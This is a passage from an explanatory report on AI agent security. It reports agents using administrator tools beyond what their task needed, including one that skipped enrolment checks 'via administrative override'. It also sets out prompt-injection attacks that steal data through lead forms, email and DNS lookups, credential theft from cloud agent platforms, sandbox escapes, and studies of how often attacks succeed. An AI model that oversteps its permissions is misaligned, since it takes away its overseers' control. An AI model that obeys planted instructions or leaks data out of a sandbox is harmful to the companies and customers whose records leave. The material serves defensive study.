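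A year after ForcedLeak, another security firm, Zenity, got past the rule itself. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes SalesBleed, the set of flaws Zenity found in Agentforce. Zenity also planted its instructions in a Web-to-Lead form, but it took the data out through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of site names. Before a computer can contact a site, it has to look up the name, and the lookup ends at a server that the domain's owner can control. The owner can therefore read any data placed in the name, even if the browser never opens the page.

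Zenity reported SalesBleed in June 2026, and Salesforce finished fixing the gap in its address check on 18 August. Zenity had asked the agent for company names and deal sizes, but noted that it could have used the same instructions to request anything the agent's search tool could reach.

### ShareLeak and PipeLeak: data sent by email

An agent that can send email can leak data without using a picture or a link. On 15 April 2026 Capsule Security, a new firm, published two attacks in which the agent emailed customer records to a stranger. An allowlist of web addresses doesn't cover this route, because the company's own mail system sends the data.

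The first attack, which Capsule called ShareLeak, affected Copilot Studio agents that handled SharePoint forms. Tenable had built its travel bot in the same Microsoft product. The attacker wrote instructions in a form's comment box, disguised as a message from the system's operator. In Capsule's tests, Copilot Studio added this text directly to the agent's instructions. The agent then collected customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected SharePoint lists and sent them out through Outlook, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026).

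Like ForcedLeak, the second attack, PipeLeak, targeted Agentforce through a public lead form. When an employee asked the agent to look at one lead, it emailed many leads outside the company. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, said the researchers never hit a limit on how many records it would send. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that the employee got no sign that anything had left the company.

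Neither attack was entirely new. In July 2025 Zenity had built a copy of a customer-service agent that Microsoft used as a showcase, and got it to reply with customer data by emailing it instructions. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) called Zenity's report "sobering", although its author is generally suspicious of security researchers' reports because so many exaggerate. Capsule had a reason to exaggerate, because it sells software that checks an agent's actions before they happen, and it launched publicly and announced $7 million in funding on the day it published. But Microsoft confirmed ShareLeak, and Salesforce accepted that the prompt injection in PipeLeak was real.

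The two companies responded differently. Microsoft fixed ShareLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and assigned it CVE-2026-21520, with a severity score of 7.5. Capsule considered a CVE entry highly unusual for a prompt injection in a product for building agents. Customers can check the official record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), but its title is general and Microsoft's description mentions neither forms nor email.

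Salesforce had issued no CVE or public notice for PipeLeak by 15 April. It told Capsule that the email route was "configuration-specific", meaning it depended on how a customer had set up the agent. It also pointed to an optional setting that requires a person to confirm the agent's actions. Capsule objected that a product should be safe by default.

Salesforce appears to have changed that default since then. Claw Times, a news aggregator, reports that the company told VentureBeat it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now requires confirmation for email actions unless a customer turns it off. VentureBeat's article did not contain this statement on the evening of 15 April, so it may have been added later. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) also says that both companies patched their products. Rather than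 rely on either report, an administrator can check in a few minutes whether the agent asks before it sends a test email.

### Did data still leave after Microsoft's patch?

VentureBeat's headline gives the impression that the ShareLeak attack still worked after Microsoft patched it, and Claw Times says so outright under the heading "The Patch That Didn't Hold". If that were true, every company with a Copilot Studio agent that reads public forms would still be exposed.

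The text of VentureBeat's article doesn't support this reading of its headline. Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025, Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December, and the patch followed on 15 January 2026. "Exfiltrated anyway" refers to Capsule's testing, when Microsoft's safety software flagged the request as suspicious but the agent still sent the email. VentureBeat doesn't describe any test after 15 January, and CSO Online also mentions the flagged request before it mentions the patch. Claw Times seems to have misread the sequence. It also calls the patch four months old, although its own dates make it three.

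There is no good evidence that Microsoft's patch failed, and little public evidence about what it changed. Microsoft may have separated form text from the agent's instructions, or it may only have blocked the kind of text that Capsule used, in which case a different injection might get through.

A company can test whether its agent still follows instructions from a form by having an employee submit one that asks the agent to include a harmless, unusual word in its next message. If the word appears, the agent is still following those instructions. If it doesn't, different wording might work, so the company still needs to control where the agent can send data.

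### Demonstrations and known attacks

ForcedLeak, ShareLeak, PipeLeak and SalesBleed were all demonstrations by researchers. None of the reports on them describes a criminal using the same method against a real company. Microsoft listed ShareLeak as "Not Exploited", according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), and CISA also recorded no exploitation, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026).

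These assessments cover a single flaw and don't measure how often people plant instructions in forms. Such an attack would also be easy to miss. In PipeLeak, the agent used an email tool that the company had given it, so the message looked legitimate. In ShareLeak, Microsoft's data-loss prevention software, which looks for sensitive data leaving a company, did nothing because the message went through an approved Outlook action. In the statement about ForcedLeak that Martin quotes, Salesforce describes the patches but doesn't say whether it looked for earlier thefts.

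Companies can check for past attacks themselves. A form leaves better evidence than a picture request, because the submitted text stays in the database unless someone deletes the lead. Noma recommends searching old leads for unusual instructions or formatting. A web address or page code in a description box is worth checking, although some honest enquirers will link to their own websites. Companies can also search their mail logs for messages from the agent to outsiders, particularly long ones or ones that mention several customers.

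VentureBeat advises Copilot Studio customers to check the period from 24 November 2025 to 15 January 2026. That period is probably too short, because it starts on the day Capsule found the flaw. The flaw must have existed before then, and someone else could have found it earlier. The check should start from the day the company first connected the agent to a public form.

Researchers keep finding similar flaws. Itay Ravia of Aim Labs, which discovered one called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, told The Hacker News in September 2025 that more would appear in popular agents. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a general office assistant, so it reads far more than a sales agent does. In June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another way to steal emails and files through it, which needed one click from the victim. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more that started with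 an email and needed no click.

### What would have stopped the data from leaving

The simplest defense is to mark outside text as untrusted. In ShareLeak, the form text could pass for a message from the operator because Copilot Studio had joined it to the operator's real instructions. Software can keep the two apart, label the form text and remove anything in it that imitates a label. This takes little work and would have made Capsule's trick harder. But Noma's text contained questions that the employee had told the agent to answer, and it didn't imitate anybody. The model still reads labelled text, so it may follow requests in it.

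The label is more useful to the software around the model. Once Ben's agent has opened a lead from the public form, that software can disable the email tool until the task ends, whatever text the lead contains. Researchers have tested this and other limits on agents.

Filters try to recognize malicious text before the agent acts on it. After Zenity's 2025 demonstration, Microsoft issued a fix that appeared to be mainly such a filter. Zenity's prompts stopped working, but the firm concluded on the Cloud Security Alliance's site that Microsoft had blocked those particular prompts. That November, Capsule got different text through a SharePoint form. Salesforce also offers prompt injection detection, but PromptArmor describes it as a test version and says that Salesforce appears to train AI on the data of customers who turn it on. Companies that handle confidential enquiries may not want their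 data used this way.

A filter also has to stop the agent when it flags a request. If Microsoft's filter had paused the agent until someone reviewed Capsule's request, instead of only issuing a warning, the demonstration would have failed. False alarms would often interrupt a busy agent, but a company could limit the pause to tasks that send data outside.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* argues that the outbound route is the only part of the lethal trifecta that anyone can realistically control. That is fair for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which has to read its user's emails and files to be useful. It is much less true of Ben's agent, which needed only the one lead Ben asked about to draft a reply.

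The company could therefore limit the lookup tool to the lead that Ben has open, with the software, not the model, supplying the record number. This limit would have made ForcedLeak and PipeLeak nearly worthless. The stranger could still have taken over the agent, but would have received little more than their own enquiry and any notes the sales team had added. Running the agent with Ben's permissions would not have achieved this, because a salesperson can usually read all the leads.

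An agent that can read only one lead can't check whether someone else at the same clinic has already been in touch, which Ben may want to know. To answer that, the lookup tool could return a yes or no and the name of the colleague in charge, without the other lead's contact details. For reports on all leads, the company could use a second agent that reads totals and sales stages but never opens the description box. That agent would have access to private data but not to text from strangers.

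Salesforce customers can also mask sensitive data by having the software replace names, email addresses and similar details with placeholders before the model sees them. PromptArmor recommends this because a model can't copy an address it never received. But a company should check when the software restores the real details. If it restores them in a message just before sending it, the agent can still leak them by including the placeholders.

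Restricting the agent to fixed email recipients deals more directly with how data leaves in PipeLeak. Allowing only the address on the lead would not stop the attack, because that address belongs to the attacker, who would still receive the stolen records. VentureBeat suggests restricting outgoing email to the company's own domain. The agent would then send its draft to Ben, who would forward it to the customer.

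An agent's email can leak data even if it goes only to someone inside the company. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could email its own user without approval. The emails could contain external images, which sent data to the attacker when the user opened the message, as in ForcedLeak. Restricting recipients therefore works only if the software also removes images and unapproved links from the agent's messages. A company that wants to reply to customers automatically can use a fixed template that thanks them for the enquiry and names a salesperson, without letting the model add anything.

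Companies can enforce such rules in Copilot Studio. According to VentureBeat, it can send each tool call to outside security software, which approves or blocks the call before it runs. Capsule's product uses small language models to judge whether a call fits the agent's purpose. Elia Zaitsev of CrowdStrike, which sells a competing approach, objects that judging intent will sometimes fail. Blocking all email to outside addresses doesn't require judging intent, so it is the better starting point for an agent with a narrow purpose.

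The last defense is confirmation by a person, which Salesforce now reportedly requires for email actions. If Ben answers 40 leads a day and spends 15 seconds checking each message, the checks take him ten minutes, and agents can still save him much more time than that on research and drafting. Paz dismissed the idea of confirmation, telling VentureBeat, "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent," but Salesforce's default covers email, not every operation.

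Requiring approval before a message is sent works better against this attack than against the one on ServiceNow, where the approval request went to the impostor. Here it goes to Ben, who knows that a reply to one clinic should not contain a list of other clinics. The preview has to show him the full message and the recipient, because he can't judge the reply from a button that says only "Send reply?" It should also be plain text, since loading images may send the data out while he is still reading. After several hundred harmless messages, he will probably stop reading closely, so the limit on which leads the agent can read should stay in place.

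Human review would have been harder to use against ShareLeak, because a form submission can start a Copilot Studio agent with no employee present. The company would have to hold the agent's outgoing messages in a queue until someone reviewed them. That delay would remove most of the benefit of an agent that answers enquiries at night, and replies from a fixed template would serve customers better.

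## Google and Amazon agent platforms: default permissions and outbound network access

Company agents that write and run programs have more ways to reach data and send it out than a sales agent that can only look up leads and draft email. In 2025 and 2026, researchers examined two cloud platforms that run such agents, Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore. An agent with the default permissions on either platform could read far more of a company's data than its job required. Data could also leave a sandbox on Amazon's platform that supposedly had no network access.

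### How a running agent gets its credentials

Suppose a catering wholesaler has a chatbot that prices orders. When a café uploads a spreadsheet of what it needs, the chatbot writes a short program to calculate the total, because a program does arithmetic more reliably than a language model. Tomas, the wholesaler's developer, runs the chatbot on a cloud provider's computers. The price list is in the wholesaler's cloud storage, so the chatbot's code needs a credential to read it.

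Anyone who copies code that contains a key also gets the key, so cloud providers let the agent use an identity attached to the machine it runs on. On Google Cloud this identity is a service account, and on AWS it is a role, a set of permissions that a program can take on temporarily. When a chatbot needs a stored file, such as a price list, its code sends a request to the metadata service, an internal web address that programs on the machine can reach. The metadata service returns a temporary credential for the attached identity, which the code presents to the storage service.

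This means Tomas doesn't have to store a password, but the metadata service doesn't check who wrote the program requesting the credential. It gives the credential to Tomas's own code, to a package he downloaded, or to a program that the model wrote because of a line hidden in a café's spreadsheet. Anyone who can run code inside the agent can therefore use every permission its identity has.

### What Google's default identity could read

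*Double Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team at the security firm Palo Alto Networks, shows how much access an agent's credential can give. The researchers built an agent with Google's development kit and ran it on Agent Engine. They gave it a tool that requested the credential from the metadata service and included it in the agent's reply. They then used the credential outside the agent.

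The credential belonged to a service account that Google creates, manages and attaches to agents by default. It could list and read every file in the cloud storage of its project, the workspace in which a company groups its Google Cloud resources. If Tomas's company kept customer contracts in the same project as its price list, the pricing chatbot could read the contracts. The storage permissions Unit 42 lists allow reading files but not changing or deleting them.

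The same credential gave access to some of Google's own storage. The researchers used it to download private software packages that make up the agent service. Ordinary customer accounts could not open these packages. Google confirmed that the service account could not alter the packages in use, so an attacker could not have tampered with other customers' agents this way.

Unit 42 also found that the credential's scopes covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. By default, the service account could not open anyone's mail or files, because that required a separate permission. But customers could not edit the scopes, so if an administrator later granted that permission by mistake, the scopes would not limit the damage.

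The attack required malicious code inside the agent, which the researchers put there themselves. An outsider would have to persuade a company to deploy a malicious agent, perhaps by sharing it as a free tool. The study doesn't show that a customer could obtain an uncompromised chatbot's credential by talking to it.

A disgruntled employee, or someone using a stolen employee account, has an easier route. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), a report from the security firm XM Cyber, describes an attack that used the platform as a confused deputy. The researchers started with an account that could update an existing agent but not read the company's storage, and they added hidden code to a currency-conversion tool. When someone used the tool, the code ran and got the credential of the same default service account, which let it read the agents' chats and memories as well as stored files.

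Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the service was "working as intended". They advise companies to restrict who may update an agent. That is sensible, but anyone who can still update the agent can read every file in the project if it uses the default identity.

Google's advice to Unit 42, which addresses both attacks, is for a company to create its own service account and specify it when deploying the agent. Tomas would create one that can read only the price list, so malicious code in the chatbot could steal the price list but not the contracts. Google also revised its documentation to explain which accounts the platform uses.

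### Google's defaults now

Google has since absorbed Vertex AI into Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment*. Google's documentation now calls the service Agent Runtime, so administrators who search for the names in the researchers' reports may not find the right settings.

In August 2026, agents still used the shared, Google-managed service account by default, according to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*. Google lists that account's current permissions in a separate reference, which an administrator should check before relying on Unit 42's description.

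Google now recommends agent identity, a newer option that gives each agent its own identity. By default, the agent can call models, write logs and use its own sessions and memories, but the company deploying it has to grant it access to anything else. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* announced in 2026 that the feature was generally available for Agent Runtime.

Agent identity also ties each token to the place where the agent runs. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* says that Google's services reject the token if someone presents it from elsewhere. This would have stopped Unit 42 from using the credential outside the agent. Similarly, binding tokens to the requesting application might have helped Drift's customers. But malicious code can still use the token from inside the agent, so Tomas has to keep the permissions narrow as well.

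Developers have to select agent identity when they create an agent, so older agents probably still use the shared account. Google's console lists the identity of each deployed agent, which makes those on the shared account easy to find.

### Amazon's sandbox and name lookups

AgentCore's Code Interpreter runs the programs that an agent writes and offers three network modes. Public mode gives programs access to the whole internet. VPC mode connects them to a virtual private cloud, a private network that the customer controls. AWS originally described the third, sandbox mode, as "complete isolation with no external access".

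BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes a gap in that isolation, which the security firm reported to AWS in September 2025. Programs in the sandbox could not open a website but could still look up its domain name. Unit 42 reported the same gap in November.

Such lookups can carry data out, as in Zenity's attack on Agentforce. A program can look up a name that begins with a stolen password and ends with a domain the attacker owns, and the attacker can then read the password in the log of the domain's name server.

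The attacker can also send data back. The domain's owner chooses the numerical address that answers a lookup, and a program can treat its numbers as coded text. In BeyondTrust's test, the researchers sent new commands into the sandbox in these answers and received the results through further lookups.

BeyondTrust put at most 60 characters of encoded data in each part of a domain name. At one such part per DNS lookup, sending out a one-megabyte customer list would take more than 20,000 lookups. A company that monitors lookups should notice so many long names under one unfamiliar domain, but it would probably miss a stolen password, which fits in a single lookup.

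In BeyondTrust's demonstration, an agent read a spreadsheet containing planted instructions and wrote a program that followed them. The program contacted the researchers' server, and the researchers used that connection to list the storage in their own test account and copy invented customer records, keys and revenue figures.

An attacker first needed a way to run code in the interpreter. For Tomas's chatbot, a spreadsheet with planted text might be enough, and any café can upload one, although BeyondTrust doesn't report how often a model would follow the text. A tampered software package could also run the code, and the interpreter includes more than 270 third-party packages. The attacker also needed the interpreter to have a role that let it read something worth stealing. Without that, the attacker could take only what was already in the session, such as the café's own order.

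Unit 42 argues that calling the interpreter a "sandbox" encouraged customers to give it powerful roles that they would never give an interpreter with internet access. It doesn't say how many customers did so, but the reasoning is plausible because a developer who trusts network isolation to prevent data leaks has less reason to limit what the program can read.

### Amazon's position and the later fix

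AWS reproduced BeyondTrust's finding within three days and deployed a fix on 1 November 2025. By 17 November it had withdrawn the fix because of "other factors", and on 23 December it told the researchers it would change its documentation instead. AWS rated the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and sent the researchers a $100 gift card.

AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected". It had left name resolution on so that programs could reach S3, Amazon's file storage service. It advised customers who needed complete isolation to use VPC mode, where they can filter name lookups with a DNS firewall. It also revised the developer guide to say that the sandbox could reach S3 and resolve names.

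The explanation covers only part of what the sandbox allowed. A program that uses S3 has to look up S3's address, but it doesn't need to look up unrelated domains. On 15 April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published, AWS stopped the sandbox from resolving other names. The withdrawn fix suggests that this change was harder to make than it sounds.

Sonrai Security's *Global S3* confirms the fix with a test in which S3's domain name resolved and Google's did not. Many older reports are now out of date. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* describes AWS's position in March, when it had decided against a patch. BeyondTrust added a note about the fix at the top of its report but still warns in its recommendations that data can leave through name lookups.

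### Storage as a second exit

The fix left another way to get data out of the sandbox. Nigel Sood, who wrote the Sonrai report, found that a program in the sandbox could read and write files in another organization's S3 storage, even if the customer had given the interpreter no role. An attacker with an AWS account could therefore have the program write stolen data to the attacker's own storage, which is much easier than sending it out in thousands of lookups.

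The weakness resembles the one in a web allowlist that includes a public form service.

Sood doesn't consider this a vulnerability, because AWS designed the sandbox to reach S3. He also accepts that AWS can't know which storage each customer needs, and that a new restriction might break legitimate work. But a company would be wrong to assume that "sandbox" means "offline". In May 2026, AWS's *Resource management* described the mode as providing "limited external network access", including access to S3. AWS also offers an automatic configuration check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, which marks a custom interpreter as non-compliant if it uses either public or sandbox mode.

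### A toolkit role that reached across the account

The AgentCore starter toolkit, which helps developers get an agent running quickly, can create the agent's role for them. BeyondTrust and Unit 42 both found that role much too broad. According to BeyondTrust, it could read all S3 storage in the company's AWS account and had full access to its DynamoDB databases and to Secrets Manager, where companies keep passwords and keys.

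In the second part of its study, Unit 42 found that the role let one agent read or alter the memories of other agents in the same account, start them, run code in their interpreters and download their container images, which are packaged copies of an agent's software. Unit 42 called this "Agent God Mode".

To reach another agent's memory, an agent needed that memory's ID, which was hard to guess. But the researchers downloaded the other agent's container image and found the ID in a file inside it. A hard-to-guess ID does not replace a permission check, and the same applies to record numbers like McHire's.

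An attacker first had to take control of an agent that had this role. Running code in the interpreter was not necessarily enough, because the interpreter has its own role. However, AWS lets customers use one role for both, and BeyondTrust found published examples that gave the toolkit's role to the interpreter. If Tomas had copied one of them, a line planted in a café's spreadsheet could have exposed every password in the wholesaler's account.

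An attacker could also steal the agent's credential without running any code. Many agents have a tool that opens web pages. If the tool accepts any address, an attacker can make it open the metadata service's internal address and return the contents. This flaw is called server-side request forgery. The usual defense is to require a program to get a session token from the metadata service, using a different type of request, before it can request the credential. A tool that only opens pages usually can't make that first request.

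AgentCore's metadata service did not require this step when Unit 42 examined it. AWS has required it for all newly deployed agents since 14 February 2026, and customers can turn off the old method on agents they deployed earlier. The change adds little protection to the Code Interpreter, because a program running there can make both requests.

AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a similar warning to its documentation. The warning only helps developers who read it before launch, and people choose a starter toolkit partly to avoid reading about permissions. Agents also tend to move from testing to real use without anyone rebuilding them.

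In *AgentCore or AgentSore*, Torkura (2026) repeated the attack in June with two test agents and looked at the records it left. By default, AWS's audit log did not show one agent reading or changing another's memory. Customers can turn on extra logging, but even then the log hides the content, so an investigator can see that someone altered the memory but not what they wrote. Torkura co-founded Mitigant, which sells attack simulations, but any customer can check the logging settings.

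None of these researchers reports an attack on a real company. But a company that used the toolkit's role and left the extra logging off could not easily rule out an attack, because of the logging gap Torkura describes.

### Amazon's defaults now

AWS no longer recommends the starter toolkit for new projects, although it remains available for existing ones. In April 2026 AWS warned that policies created by the replacement, the AgentCore CLI, also gave broad access and were unsuitable for production.

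By December, AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* no longer offered a single policy for deploying with the new tool, on the grounds that each project needs different permissions. Its example role for a running agent has no access to S3, DynamoDB or Secrets Manager, which makes it far narrower than the role BeyondTrust described.

Developers should still tighten the example before using it. It lets the agent download every container image in the account, so an attacker could search other agents' software for secrets. It also lets the agent obtain a token for any user ID the calling program supplies, without proof that the user has logged in. ServiceNow's virtual agent similarly accepted an email address without proof of login. AWS advises companies to deny the user-ID token permission in production if their users already have signed login tokens.

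A role that the toolkit created in 2025 keeps its permissions until someone edits or replaces it, so a company that has used the toolkit needs to find those roles, whatever AWS's documentation now recommends.

### How the role and the exit combine

The blast radius depends on both what the agent's role can read and where its programs can send data. For Tomas's chatbot, the combinations look like this:

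| | Open network | Closed network |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad role** (all storage and secrets in the account) | An attacker can copy customer files, contracts and passwords to an outside server. | An attacker can read the same data but has to get it out through the chatbot's replies or another approved tool. |
| **Narrow role** (price list only) | An attacker can copy the price list and the café's order. | An attacker can produce a wrong total and see prices in the chat. |

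If Tomas has time for only one change, he should narrow the role's permissions. That protects the contracts even if an attacker finds an unknown way to send data out, as happened twice with Amazon's sandbox. Restricting network access protects them only if it blocks every outbound route, and the chatbot still has to send replies. Unit 42's malicious agent on Google's platform sent out its credential in an ordinary reply, which a network filter would not have blocked.

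Narrowing the role has limits too. An agent that analyses all customers' orders needs to read them all, so a company can protect that data only by controlling where the agent can send it and who can give the agent instructions.

To close the network on AWS, Tomas would put the interpreter in VPC mode on a private network with no route to the internet. He would add a private connection to S3 with a policy that allows access only to the storage holding the price list, as Sood recommends. He would also set the DNS firewall to resolve only the names the program needs. Skipping either of these last two steps could reopen one of the ways out that the researchers used. This setup takes more work than sandbox mode, which needs almost no configuration, and is hardly worth it for an interpreter that has no role and handles only public prices.

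Some agents need access to parts of the internet, for example to check suppliers' websites. HKU SPACE's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, describes using a network firewall to limit which domains AgentCore agents can reach. DNS lookups still need a separate filter.

On Google's platform, companies can use VPC Service Controls to put a boundary around chosen cloud resources. According to Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents*, this blocks all public internet access for a deployed agent but keeps Google's own services available. VPC Service Controls aren't compatible with Agent Gateway, another Google product for controlling agents' traffic, so a company that uses the gateway has to restrict its agents some other way.

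### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and the need to test

Even a feature built to block outbound data can miss a route. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, an optional setting that limits outbound requests so that a prompt injection has fewer ways to steal data. The security firm Check Point found a way around it, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), published on 5 November.

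The problem was in a feature that previews web pages inside a chat. ChatGPT restricted what the preview could contact, but the preview could open a pop-up window without those restrictions. An attacker could use the window to send out messages from the chat. In the desktop application, this could happen without a click from the user. The attacker first had to get harmful content into the chat, for instance through a shared conversation or a customized version of ChatGPT.

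The flaw was not in the language model, so a model that resisted more injections would not have fixed the preview. The Hacker News also reports that another firm found a separate flaw in the same preview feature that let an attacker take over a user's account. In March, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had described a problem similar to the one in Amazon's sandbox, a hidden route to the internet from the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code.

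These were flaws in ChatGPT itself, so OpenAI had to fix them. But a company can test the outbound limits on its own agent before connecting it to customer data. A developer can run a harmless program inside the agent and have the program try to open an outside website, look up a name under a domain the company owns, and save a file to storage in an unrelated account. If the agent can display images, show page previews or send email, the developer should test those routes too.

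The developer also has to check whether anything reached the receiving server. In BeyondTrust's first test, the program in the sandbox reported that it could not connect, but its lookup had already reached the researchers' server. The company should repeat the tests regularly, even if it has changed nothing itself. AWS closed the lookup route on 1 November 2025 but had reopened it by 17 November, so a customer who tested only in the first days of that month could have kept believing the sandbox was sealed.

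## Experiments on limiting what an agent can do

A company can try to make its agent's language model refuse an attacker's instructions, or it can limit what the agent can do when the model obeys them. Many models have become harder to trick since early 2025, but persistent attackers still get through. Limits enforced by ordinary software have done better in tests, though they stop agents from finishing some legitimate tasks.

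### Attacks written for the target

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes an experiment by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" to mean an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent do something harmful.

The experiment used AgentDojo, a free set of tests from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. In each test, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the material the agent reads contains instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

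The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the most resistant models at the time. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of tests. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside, where the success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about a company's system.

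A model can respond differently each time it receives the same text, so CAISI also repeated its attacks. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25 attempts.

Defences added to a model have failed in the same way. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve of them, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers. In their main automated method, a program proposed an attack, scored the result, and used the score to write a better one. It beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. These are the results for some of the defences against prompt injection:

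| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
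| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, so a company that tested either defence only with those attacks would have thought it nearly perfect.

The attackers had plenty of computing power, and the program attacking the detectors could see each detector's score for how suspicious its text was. A stranger typing to a company's chatbot would lack these advantages. But Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked defences using less information. On a shared set of tests, the contestants together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, because they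 are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

### Results on newer models

Later models resist individual attempts much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, including the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, contestants had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep the user from noticing it in the agent's reply. The other nine scenarios tested only one of the two. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model.

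These rates don't predict how often attacks succeed in practice. Contestants could read the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger, which made their job easier than a real attacker's. But they had only one turn with the agent in each attempt, while a real attacker might send a second message after seeing the agent's first response. The number of successes rose steadily throughout the contest, so contestants had not exhausted the models' weaknesses by the end.

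CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones too, while the reverse was not true. A company that switches its chatbot to a cheaper model may therefore become vulnerable to existing attacks.

Repeated attempts still raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one would succeed about 38% of the time with ten attempts and more than 99% of the time with 100. The gap suggests that the model resists some attacks almost completely, while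 others succeed within fairly few attempts. An attacker who has failed fifty times may therefore do better to change the target than to keep rewording the request.

Progress in 2026 has been uneven. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed to it directly but failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October that covers 19 older and newer models, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and only 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. A weak model may do well partly because it also fails at the attacker's task.

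Buyers cannot easily compare models on prompt injection. VentureBeat found that Anthropic published success rates for repeated attempts on its Opus 4.8 model, OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no results for Gemini 3. Independent contests may fill some of the gap. Gray Swan had repeated its contest several times by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

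Willison (2026) accepts that training has made prompt injection much harder, and discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts. He still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed on the next attempt. That advice seems right for an agent that can make payments or delete records, but 6,000 failed attacks are enough reassurance for a chatbot that can only quote opening hours.

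### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

An agent can also misuse its access when nobody is attacking it. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents follow least privilege when they have a choice of tools. They wrote 544 scenarios in which an agent could complete the task with any one of six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful.

Each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the first time the agent called it, and worked on the next try. In one scenario, a user asked an agent running on the small model Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment tool returned a message that it was briefly unavailable and that the agent should retry. The agent instead used an administrator's tool that skipped all the enrolment checks, and told the user it had enrolled the student "via administrative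 override".

Six of the eleven models in the main test used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B, both small models that companies can run themselves. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. Claude did so in about 14 scenarios, or just under 3%, based on adding up its results for each type of risk.

The errors caused much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, but it chose one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. Some of these choices look fairly reasonable, since a person who had seen two tools fail might not try the third either. But real services also have outages, and an agent that behaves well in a demonstration may start using administrator tools when its normal ones stop responding.

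Yang and colleagues tried three remedies:

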